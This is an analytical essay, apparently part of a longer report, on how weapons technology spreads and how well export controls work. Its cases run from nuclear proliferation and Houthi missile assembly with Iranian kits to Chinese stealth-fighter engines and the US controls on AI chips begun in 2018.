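In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested whether countries that receive "sensitive" foreign help are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He defined sensitive help as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants, and found at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002. France, for example, gave Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant. Kroenig compared countries year by year, allowing for differences such as industrial capacity and security threats, and found that those that had received sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

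Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train people and make a bomb look achievable.

Both results fit the history of India and Israel, but they may overstate the effect of assistance. A government that already wants a bomb has more reason to seek help, so its ambition could account for both the agreement and the weapon. Montgomery argues that the states seeking help are often the least able to use it, which could instead lead the results to understate the effect. Because only ten states have ever built a bomb, a few cases can substantially change the estimates of who succeeds.

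### Delay, deterrence and detection

Controls and the threat of sanctions probably had most of their effect on states that gave up early or never started. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, analysed countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that the threat of American sanctions deterred those that depended on the United States for trade or protection. Since the late 1970s, only regimes insulated from such pressure have tried to build the bomb, and sanctions are least likely to stop them. Judging the policy only by cases where Washington imposed sanctions therefore underrates it. This pattern also complicates Hymans's comparison, because if the states that gave up were the better-run ones, the later projects would look worse managed even if management in general had not changed.

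The delays are harder to measure. The embargo that left Libya's equipment in Dubai delayed delivery by as much as five years, but Libya could not use the machines when they came, so it probably lost little. Pakistan had engineers ready to work, so each blocked order may have caused a real delay, though nobody seems to have calculated the total.

Foreign purchases also exposed programmes. A suspicious order alerted Britain to Pakistan's centrifuges in 1976, and North Korea revealed its own programme by ordering metal tubes whose dimensions indicated their purpose. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, finding one customer helped investigators recognise the others. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They watched the network until October 2003, when they had the ship *BBC China* stopped with centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme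 that December. Libya had received more equipment while they watched, but the surveillance allowed the two governments to break up the network.

Export controls make this kind of detection easier because they force buyers to use front companies and false descriptions, which leave more evidence to notice. Fear of exposure can also deter a buyer. In the late 1980s, German firms offered Iraq a $120 million workshop that it secretly wanted for making bomb parts. Iraq declined after its negotiators reported that the firms had seen through the cover story.

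But detection through trade works only if somebody notices the orders and interprets them correctly. Western intelligence missed the scale of Iraq's programme throughout the 1980s, when Iraq did much of its buying in Europe. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials wrongly took metal tubes that Iraq had ordered for rockets as evidence of a revived centrifuge programme. Detection through trade would also fail against a state that built simple centrifuges entirely from its own supplies, as Kemp describes.

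## Armed groups that acquired missiles, drones and chemical weapons, 1990–2026

Armed groups usually have even fewer means of learning to build weapons than the poorer states that tried to build nuclear ones. Few have factories of their own, or experienced engineers to train new ones. Yet the Houthis, a movement from northern Yemen, have fired missiles at targets about 2,000 kilometres away. Iran backed both the Houthis and Hezbollah in Lebanon, sending them parts and instructors. Islamic State bought small civilian drones. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and scientists but nobody to teach them, and most of its weapons projects failed.

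### Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis

Iran helped found Hezbollah in the early 1980s and for decades sent it rockets and missiles, mostly through Syria. It also helped the group make its own weapons. In 2022 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said the group was making drones and turning rockets into precision missiles inside Lebanon. The supply route depended on a friendly government in Damascus, which fell in December 2024.

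Hezbollah advisers began working with the Houthis around 2006, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study that draws on about 150 interviews and records of about 140 seizures. When the Houthis took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014, their best weapons were anti-tank missiles. They then captured the army's Soviet and North Korean Scuds, which had probably run out by mid-2017. Since about 2018 they have relied on Iranian designs.

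The Houthis at first received Iranian weapons whole, but around 2018 they began assembling more of them in Yemen. UN investigators noticed the change because the workmanship was worse than on earlier, Iranian-made weapons. Parts and materials accounted for about 35 per cent of recorded seizures by 2020, and for more than 80 per cent of seized items in 2024 and 2025. The share of seized items that came from Iran fell from 37.5 per cent between 2015 and 2018 to 21 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while China's share rose from 5 to 35 per cent.

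These figures cover only seized items, which may differ from those that got through, and the early sample has only forty items. In 2025, air strikes damaged the Houthi-held port of Hodeidah, and ships diverted to Aden, where government customs officers could open their containers. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) lists 265 ships calling at Aden in the first half of that year, up from 187 a year earlier, and notes a rise in seizures. Chinese goods mostly come by container, so part of China's growing share may reflect better inspection. Other evidence also supports the shift to local assembly, including satellite measurements showing more light at night around suspected workshops from 2020 onwards.

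In *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, documented more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. Only 5 per cent came from Iran and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories, according to *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026). Iran's role was much larger than that figure suggests, because an Iranian missile can contain many foreign electronic parts. The components came as kits, with codes showing which weapon each belonged to, and the missile names were the Iranian ones, not those the Houthis use. Somebody in Iran had evidently chosen the parts and sorted them for a customer who knew how to assemble them.

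The Houthis received far more training than Libya, which had left many of the Khan network's crates unopened. Century Foundation researchers documented 30 to 40 Houthi operatives training in Syria in 2023, and more than 70 at a single session in Iraq the next year. Estimates of foreign advisers in Yemen range from "dozens", according to a former senior American military leader, to more than 1,500, according to Yemeni politicians, who have reason to stress foreign involvement. The training seems to have made the programme harder to destroy. Air strikes in 2025 reduced the Houthis' stocks and killed some of their technical experts, but UN investigators judged that enough capability remained, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis Attack Capabilities*.

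The Houthis still cannot make their most complex weapons alone. They produce some of the simpler missile parts but depend on Iran for the design, the guidance system and other critical components. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 therefore put these supplies at risk. Robinson of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the Houthis joined the war on 28 March by firing a missile at Israel, and by November they were attacking Saudi Arabia as well. This suggests that they could keep fighting for some months while Iran was under attack, although they may have been using up stocks.

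The Houthis have also begun to train others. One man told the UN panel that two Houthi military engineers had gone to Somalia to train the Islamist group al-Shabaab, and that he had helped nearly 400 Somalis travel to Yemen for military and ideological training. Ellis described this kind of "secondary proliferation" among states, and it is now happening between armed groups.

### Islamic State's civilian drones

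Islamic State had no state patron, but it held territory, collected tax and oil revenue, and ran workshops in cities such as Mosul. By 2016 it was using small civilian drones for reconnaissance and attack. Some of its equipment came through companies connected to Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi computer engineer who had run a business in Cardiff. An American air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, but the drone programme continued.

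Islamic State needed little teaching because manufacturers had designed the drones for hobbyists, who could fly them without understanding the engineering. But what the group learned from using them was not enough to build larger or longer-range aircraft. In 2017 DJI, the leading Chinese manufacturer, used its software to bar its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria. The group lost Mosul that July, so it is hard to say how much the restriction achieved.

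### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then decided to hasten the apocalypse he had been predicting. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the weapons programmes that followed, with help from key members, some of them on death row.

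Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it on several occasions, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its biological weapons programme was larger than that of any other known non-state group, but apparently harmed nobody. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the head of the programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, but lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig making the same point: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought trained chemists could rely more on written instructions.

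Bad management also contributed. Asahara set priorities on a whim, and members assigned to develop weapons also went to Serbia to research earthquake machines. The group repeatedly moved on to mass production without evidence that the earlier steps had worked. Hymans blamed similar habits for the failure of later nuclear projects.

Fear of discovery also held the cult back. It avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, apparently because investigators might have traced a purchase. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a land fraud, members expected a raid and the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks so much went wrong that fixing any one problem would not have been enough.

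### Horowitz's theory and the Gillis' objections

According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, whether a state or group takes up a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. Expensive innovations spread only to those who can pay, while flexible organisations should be more likely than rigid ones to adopt cheap innovations that disrupt established routines.

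Suicide bombing is a convenient test because it costs little, so differences in which groups adopt it should come mainly from how they are organised. Horowitz analysed 233 terrorist groups, using age as a sign of organisational rigidity, and found that older groups were less likely to adopt the tactic.

In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) defend their earlier criticism of this test. Horowitz measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had disbanded long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore has an age of 23 and one that existed only in 2005 has an age of 1, although neither had time to become bureaucratic. A group's age on this measure depends only on when it was founded. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 started after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some may have formed because their founders already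 wanted to use it. The Gillis think size is a better measure of rigidity, and Horowitz had suggested in a footnote that larger groups might be slower to adopt.

They also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to do so, when some may not have wanted to. To account for motive, they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army to the analysis, reasoning that groups facing a well-protected enemy have more reason to try unconventional tactics. With this addition, a group's age no longer had a significant effect in seven of their nine statistical models.

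Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets, so a count of armoured vehicles is weak evidence about motive. He also said that the theory's core prediction concerned whether a group began before or after 1981, when the tactic first appeared. The first reply is reasonable, and the Gillis accept that their measure is imperfect. The second is weaker because later groups also had more examples to imitate, whether or not they were more flexible.

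The Gillis seem right that the test does not establish the theory, but they do not reject it entirely. In separate work, they argue that organisational demands do limit the spread of drone warfare.

Adoption-capacity theory fits Islamic State best, because civilian drones were cheap and a young organisation could form new units around them. It also helps explain the Houthis if Iran is included, since Iran supplied expensive technology and much of the organisation for using it. It explains Aum poorly, which was young, rich and willing to try almost anything, but lacked practical skill. The Gillis' emphasis on motive suits the Houthis, who from 2015 faced Saudi and Emirati air forces they could not match, and Islamic State, which was fighting several better-equipped armies. Motive is better at explaining why these groups wanted new weapons than how they got them. For Aum, Polanyi's account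 of tacit knowledge is more useful than either theory.

### Controls on commercial parts

Control lists work best on goods that have few makers and few civilian buyers. The missile regime's list suits large missiles, but a small drone may contain motors, batteries and navigation units that are also used in civilian products. If a government restricts one model, the buyer can usually find another.

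Customs officers have trouble recognising such parts. In its latest report, the UN panel warns that some customs codes do not distinguish products by their technical features, according to i24NEWS's *كيف يصنع الحوثيون أسلحتهم؟*, an Arabic-language summary. The panel compared Yemen's imports in 2014 and 2024 and concluded that changes in trade can point to a risk but cannot prove military use. Officers also have to find parts hidden among ordinary goods. In November 2024, officers at Aden searched a container from China with 592 declared cartons of school supplies belonging to about 50 companies. They also found three undeclared cartons of electronics that could help the Houthis find and attack ships.

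Even a catch-all clause depends on somebody knowing who will receive the goods. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 41 shipping documents for cargo heading towards Houthi territory in 2026. In 25 cases the named importer changed while the goods were at sea, so an exporter who had checked the original name would have learned little about who would receive them.

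A November 2025 paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines the wider problem of civilian technology in military equipment, using facial recognition as its example. Governments are reluctant to restrict products that civilians already use widely, and they want broad international agreement first, which has become harder to reach. Many companies developing these technologies don't know the export rules. Software, such as a downloadable AI model, can leave a country without passing through customs. SIPRI recommends setting technical thresholds carefully so that controls cover the risky versions without disrupting ordinary trade. It also wants companies to investigate how customers might misuse their products, a practice known as human rights due diligence.

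Due diligence seems better suited to a company selling facial recognition to a police force, where the customer is known and the contract is large, than to a factory selling cheap engines through brokers. Manufacturers and online marketplaces might still help by looking for unusual patterns in their orders.

### Interdiction and tracing

Navies and Yemeni forces have made some very large seizures, but they evidently missed most of what Iran sent the Houthis. In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a faction loyal to the Yemeni government, stopped a boat carrying about 750 tons of weapons, parts and chemicals. Its officials, citing the crew, said the boat had made the same trip twelve times in the previous eighteen months. By early 2026 patrols had caught only five ballistic missile motors in the whole war, all in one shipment. The Houthis had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles by then,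 though some of the early ones came from captured stocks.

Enforcement seems to have worked better when more forces were trying to stop smuggling. Yemeni officers consider it to have been most effective from 2018 to 2020, when Saudi- and Emirati-backed forces held the main smuggling corridors and restricted the ports. Saudi Arabia relaxed its checks after the 2022 truce, and the flow of goods apparently peaked in 2023. Warships from more than fifteen countries patrolled the Red Sea in 2024, but some European and American officers told The Century Foundation's researchers that their mandates did not cover smuggling.

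The blockade may also have encouraged local assembly. Kits are harder to detect than complete missiles, so the blockade gave Iran and the Houthis a reason to prefer them, and the Houthis learned more from assembling kits than they would have from receiving finished weapons. Nobody seems to have estimated how long the controls delayed any Houthi weapon.

Tracing has mostly produced evidence. The Iranian labels on the kits suggested that the Houthis had not become largely self-reliant. Some of the electronics were less than two years old, so the Houthis' suppliers were still buying parts. Tracing can also identify people to punish. After officers at Aden seized drone parts in 2023, the United States imposed sanctions in June 2024 on Ali al-Wazir, a Houthi procurement agent with businesses in China.

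Getting governments to act on such evidence is harder. In July 2026 the United States told the Security Council that more than 70 per cent of the restricted dual-use items seized between January 2025 and April 2026 had come from China. China denied American claims linking it to Houthi supplies, according to a UN meeting summary. The UN inspectors in Djibouti, who check ships bound for Houthi ports, can search cargo but not seize it.

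On 12 November 2026 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2837, which prepares controls on components and chemicals going to the Houthis. Libnanews' *Yemen* (2026) reports that the council intends to decide by 11 January 2027 what states should do about items that its experts identify. Linking the list of items to one recipient could spare much of the ordinary trade in these goods, but Russia warned that restrictions might obstruct legitimate commerce and humanitarian work. Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026) reports that the council also asked for the panel of experts to grow from four members to six. The panel had written its 2025 report without an arms expert because the UN had not yet appointed one.

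## Copying complex weapons and replacing denied ones, 1985–2026

The Houthis can assemble a missile from a kit of Iranian parts, but copying a stealth fighter is much harder, even for a large state that has stolen some of the drawings. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become much more complex since the late nineteenth century and therefore harder to copy, which has reduced Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness". If they are right, the leader in such weapons should stay ahead for longer than most scholars of international relations assume, with or without export controls.

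### Why complexity makes copying harder

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Each new part can cause problems for the others. An aircraft with *n* parts has up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible conflicts between pairs of parts, which is about 45,000 for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. The true number is far smaller because most parts never affect each other. But the Gillis point out that the systems of a modern fighter depend on each other so closely that engineers cannot easily split the aircraft into independent sections.

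Parts also have to fit more precisely. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Software has also grown. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 stealth fighter has about 1.7 million. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, describe 5.9 defects per thousand lines as a relatively low rate, but at that rate the F-22's code would contain about 10,000 defects.

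A follower therefore needs much more absorptive capacity, of a very specific kind, before it can use what it copies. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. A car maker could not do this today, because developing fighters requires supersonic wind tunnels, radar test facilities and people with years of experience using them. The Gillis also cite Soviet submarine propellers, which Soviet machine tools could not cut accurately enough even after spies had passed on the American method.

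Much of the know-how is tacit and is now spread across teams. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson of Lockheed, who designed some of the most advanced aircraft ever built, thought the company's first stealth aircraft, the F-117, would never fly. Its shape could not have flown without flight-control software, which dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. No single engineer could carry the essentials of an F-35 to another country in his head, as Samuel Slater did when he took those of a cotton mill to America.

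Even the inventor can lose this kind of knowledge. In the 1990s the United States began refurbishing some nuclear warheads and found that nobody could reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made in the 1980s. The staff had left and few records remained. It took more than a decade to recover the process, the Gillis write in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019). They add that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there", with only a few problems left to solve. Espionage should therefore become more valuable to a follower as the follower improves, so China's poor results from it before 2019 may be a bad guide to later years.

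### Dreadnought and the F-22

The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers that tried to copy the most advanced weapon of their day. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany seemed badly placed to respond, with little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that costlier ships would lose him support in parliament. The navy ignored intelligence about the new design and held back research on turbines and long-range gunnery.

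Germany nevertheless caught up within three to five years. Krupp's six-inch armour was about as good as a British firm's eight-inch plate, and by 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. German shells hit 2.3 per cent of the time at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, compared with 2.45 per cent for British shells.

China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more outside help. Its hackers reportedly took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia, and learned from Russian and Israeli engineers. The resulting J-20 entered service in 2017. The Gillis thought it clearly inferior to the F-22. It had small forward wings that made it easier to detect, unreliable flight software and weak engines.

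| | Germany and *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's economic growth | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Follower's military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| Foreign technology | Limited access, and little use made of it | Hacked designs, a wreck, Russian and Israeli help |
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's version | Comparable within 3 to 5 years | In service after 12 years, still inferior in 2019 |

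The Gillis' comparison is uneven because it times the two countries from different starting points. They stress that China had not caught up after more than twenty years, but they count from the start of China's own project, while for Germany they count from the arrival of the original weapon. By the German measure, the J-20 took twelve years. That is still much slower than Germany, whose ships were also as good as Britain's.

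China's growth figures also partly reflect how poor it was in 1991. Germany in 1906 already had Krupp's steelworks and a superior chemical industry, and the Gillis credit these for its armour and shells. China's aircraft industry had experience only with Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in speed must come from the two countries' different starting points, and two cases are too few to separate this effect from that of the weapons' complexity.

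A smaller problem is their estimate that copying made each J-20 only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than an F-22. The prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. This is still modest for the country that they say has used espionage more than any other.

### The critics

The political scientist Robert Farley thought the article might overturn scholars' assumptions about how military technology spreads, according to The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019). In a follow-up column for The Diplomat, he objected that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, and that Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship first. He considered precision-guided weapons a fairer modern comparison, since they also combine existing parts and China seems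 to have mastered them. He added that many weapons governments worry about, such as ballistic and cruise missiles, are much easier to copy than stealth fighters, and he thought their spread depended more on what governments chose to do.

The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, that their theory is about change over 150 years, not about which weapons are harder to copy at a given time. *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and had some very new components. The F-22 could equally count as a rearrangement of existing technology, since it improved on stealth, engines and sensors that earlier American aircraft already had.

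This is a good defence of the comparison, but it limits the argument to the most complex weapons. Farley's point about missiles has held up well. Trimble notes in *The Weekly Debrief* that since 2015 China has deployed a weapon that outranges Raytheon's most advanced air-to-air missile, and that it fielded a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon before the United States did.

Farley also objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little when aircraft are competing with radar, since a tiny flaw can reveal a plane. They accepted that clever tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for worse stealth. Larger numbers of aircraft might too, although the Gillis did not discuss this.

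The Gillis named Michael Horowitz among the scholars who thought hardware fairly easy to copy. He had also warned that closer links with civilian industry could make military technology "lootable". He and another scholar, Shahryar Pasandideh, replied in the same journal, which printed their letters with the Gillis' answer as *Correspondence* (2019). Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, organisation can be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Some later evidence on China fits this. Major Derek Ecklebe, an American air force officer, argues in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) that China reproduced features of the F-35 in its newer J-35 fighter but put less weight on adaptable software and new tactics. The Gillis would probably answer that software is among the hardest things to copy.

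Farley's complaint that the Gillis left out export controls matters most in China's case. Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, and these restrictions may partly explain its slow progress, along with the complexity of the weapons. The history of China's jet engines offers some evidence.

### Chinese jet engines

Engines have long been the weakest part of China's aircraft industry. After its slow attempt to master the Rolls-Royce Spey, China turned to Russia for fighter engines. It imported four AL-31Fs in 2001 and about 45 a year by 2011, according to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues. Russian specialists worked alongside Chinese engineers in their factories, and China's own WS-10 engine drew on what the Chinese learned. But the Chinese engines in the J-11, China's version of the Russian Su-27 fighter,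 at one point reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's engines.

Western controls do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese factories could still import the most complex machine tools from Germany, Japan and Italy. The factories lacked people who knew how to use them well. China was no longer short of money either, since it spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. But the arms restrictions limited what Western firms could teach, so controls may have contributed to the shortage of skill.

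The F-22 can fly faster than sound without its afterburners, which burn a great deal of fuel. China began developing an engine meant to do the same, the WS-15, in the late 1990s. A WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said that engineers had found no fundamental solution to the engine's problems. The J-20 fighter therefore had to use other engines. Production aircraft switched from Russian engines to an improved WS-10 in 2019, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023).

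The engineers evidently found a solution. A J-20 flew with one WS-15 in 2022, and a June 2023 video showed one flying with two (Breaking Defense, 2023). In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of an upgraded J-20A, apparently with WS-15s, in the yellow primer typical of newly built aircraft. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* judged that the engine would narrow but not quite close the gap with the F-22. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that the J-20 is now entering service with the WS-15 and that the engine may produce more thrust than the F-22's.

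J-20As flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, describes the J-20 fleet as growing at an impressive pace. It is still unclear how quickly combat units will receive the new engine (Jutarnji list, *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali*, 2026). China has also developed a large engine to replace the Russian ones on its Y-20 transport aircraft. Kadidal and Narayanan, in *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service*, judged from photographs that it was ready for use.

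Thrust is easier to achieve than reliability. Holderness and colleagues wrote that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. In June 2026 Ecklebe still thought that problems with the WS-10 and the Russian AL-31F limited how often Chinese fighters could fly. Nobody outside China can yet say whether the WS-15 is more reliable. Chinese state media call the J-20 a shift from "follower to leader" (Li 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*), but that description seems premature for its engine.

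This record supports the Gillis on time and cost. The WS-15 took more than 25 years and entered service about 21 years after the F-22's engine, despite everything China had stolen, bought and learned. The Gillis argued that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, not that it was bound to fail. But they were too pessimistic about the WS-15 itself, and a reader in 2019 could easily have concluded that China would remain stuck.

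The lag is also shrinking. China's version of the Spey reached serial production roughly 40 years after the British original, about twice the lag on the WS-15. Cohen and Levinthal would expect a follower's lag to shrink as it gains experience. Catching up was also easier because the F-22 was a fixed target. The United States stopped making it in 2011, although it still makes the F-35.

### Australia's radar warning receivers

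A country that is denied a technology can try to develop its own, even when the supplier is a close ally. The United States refused to supply Australia with electronic equipment to protect its fighter aircraft. Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, describe how Australia spent many years developing a substitute, with some success. The United States eventually granted access to its technology, and in 2009 Australia abandoned its research on such equipment for fast jets.

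The best-known Australian product was the ALR-2002, a radar warning receiver, which tells a pilot when an enemy radar is tracking the aircraft. Government scientists and a local company took it to the demonstration stage in 15 months for $4.95 million, according to *ALR-2002 Radar Warning Receiver*, a page by Australia's defence science agency, DSTO. Turning the demonstrator into equipment that worked on several kinds of aircraft was much harder. FlightGlobal's *US restrictions are hampering the Australian Defence Force's electronic warfare plans* reports that the wider programme at one point called for only 179 sets of receivers, so the cost had to be spread over few aircraft.

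The government at first favoured the Australian ALR-2002 receiver for its F/A-18 Hornet fighters. In 2006 it chose an American receiver, Raytheon's ALR-67(V)3, because the ALR-2002 would not be ready in time. By then Australia had spent almost A$100 million on the ALR-2002, according to FlightGlobal. A newspaper report cited by Defense Industry Daily said that persisting with it would have made the project at least two years late and A$200 million over budget. In September 2009 the government also cancelled plans to put the ALR-2002 in Black Hawk helicopters, according to Australian Aviation's *Echidna cancelled* (2009).

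Whether Australia's effort made Washington relent is still debated, according to Hall and Wylie. A supplier has less reason to refuse a sale once the buyer is close to having its own version, and Hall and Wylie think a substitute can put pressure on a supplier in a way that little else can.

Reasons other than the refusal could also explain the project. Australia developed the ALR-2002 in 1992 for a different aircraft, the F-111 bomber, which needed a new receiver anyway. A short news item by Cole (2000) reports that by August 2000 Australia had asked to buy 73 of the American receivers for its Hornets. If Washington was already willing to sell them, Australia had other reasons to keep developing its own for six more years, perhaps to support local industry.

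Hall and Wylie advise governments to be wary of spending large sums on replacing denied technology, and Australia's spending on the Hornet receiver supports their advice. But Australia may have kept some of the skill it gained, which would have given it more to offer in later joint work. In 2015 the Australian government announced that its defence scientists had worked with the US Navy to improve the warning receiver in the newer Super Hornet (DSTO 2015).

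### American armed drones and Chinese sales

When the United States refused to sell armed drones, many buyers went to another supplier. Large American drones such as the Reaper fall under the strictest part of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and until 2015 the United States had let only Britain buy armed ones. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold armed drones during the 2010s to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nigeria, among others. Jordan bought Chinese drones after failing to get American ones.

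American refusals brought China customers for these drones, but China had not developed them in response. Its Wing Loong first flew in 2007, before most of these buyers began looking for drones, and the Chinese armed forces wanted such aircraft themselves. Turkey is closer to being a denied buyer that built its own, since it had tried for years to buy armed American drones before its Bayraktar TB2 became a major export, though work on Turkish drones had begun before the last American refusals.

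Chinese drones were not always a good substitute for American ones, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019 after only a few years. But they were good enough to weaken the case for refusing sales, and Washington gradually relaxed its restrictions. It allowed more sales from 2015, began treating slower drones as less sensitive in 2020, and in 2025 decided to review large drones more like aircraft than missiles. The refusals may still have delayed some buyers by a few years.

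Drones are also a difficult case for the Gillis' argument. In a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded, and that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people acknowledged. Since then, drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. The Gillis may still be right about stealthy drones that have to survive modern air defences, but cheap drones that work most of the time can be very useful if there are enough of them.

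### Processors for Chinese supercomputers

In 2015 the American government refused Intel a licence to sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer then the fastest in the world. The government suspected China was using the machine for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast and ran on about 41,000 processors designed in China.

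Work on the substitute was already well under way before the ban, so the ban probably did not backfire, although many people took the new machine as proof that it had. Engineers could hardly have designed a new processor, manufactured it in such numbers and built a machine around it in little over a year. The machine came from a different Chinese team from the one behind Tianhe-2, and that team had completed an earlier supercomputer with Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal may have brought the team more money or attention.

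Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the refusal's effect. Its engineers replaced the denied Intel parts with a Chinese accelerator, which they described publicly within months of the ban, so they had probably started on it before the ban too. The upgraded machine was running by about 2018, perhaps two years later than planned, with a peak speed close to the original target. The refusal seems to have delayed one machine without keeping China from having the world's fastest computer.

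TaihuLight's memory was slow for a machine of its size, so it did much less well on programs that constantly move data than on the standard speed test. Specialists could rewrite important programs to suit it, which is practical for a few government laboratories. Similarly, the CIA thought the Soviet Union could find enough computers for its highest-priority projects. Ordinary companies want far more chips, and they want chips that run the software they already have, as Huawei found when it set out to replace Nvidia's AI chips.

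## American controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, 2018–2024

In 2015 the United States refused Intel an export licence, which held up one Chinese supercomputer. From 2018 it cut off individual Chinese companies, and in October 2022 it denied the whole country the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It revised the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, partly to close gaps that buyers and sellers had found.

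### Why Washington chose chips

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and a great deal of computing power. Governments can do little to control the first three, because much of the data is on the open internet, researchers publish algorithms, and engineers change jobs. Computing power is easier to control because it comes from chips, which officials can count and sometimes seize. AI companies also need these chips in large numbers. In 2024, for example, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

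Few companies can supply advanced AI chips or the tools to make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and buys most of its other critical machines from a handful of American and Japanese companies. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns. A chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML therefore has no other supplier of EUV machines, whereas the Houthis' suppliers can switch from one brand of small engine to another.

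The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed but China did not make.

### From single companies to the whole country

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only after the department lifted the ban in July. In October the department put Fujian Jinhua, a new memory-chip maker, on its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. American toolmakers reportedly withdrew their engineers, and the factory did not start production on schedule.

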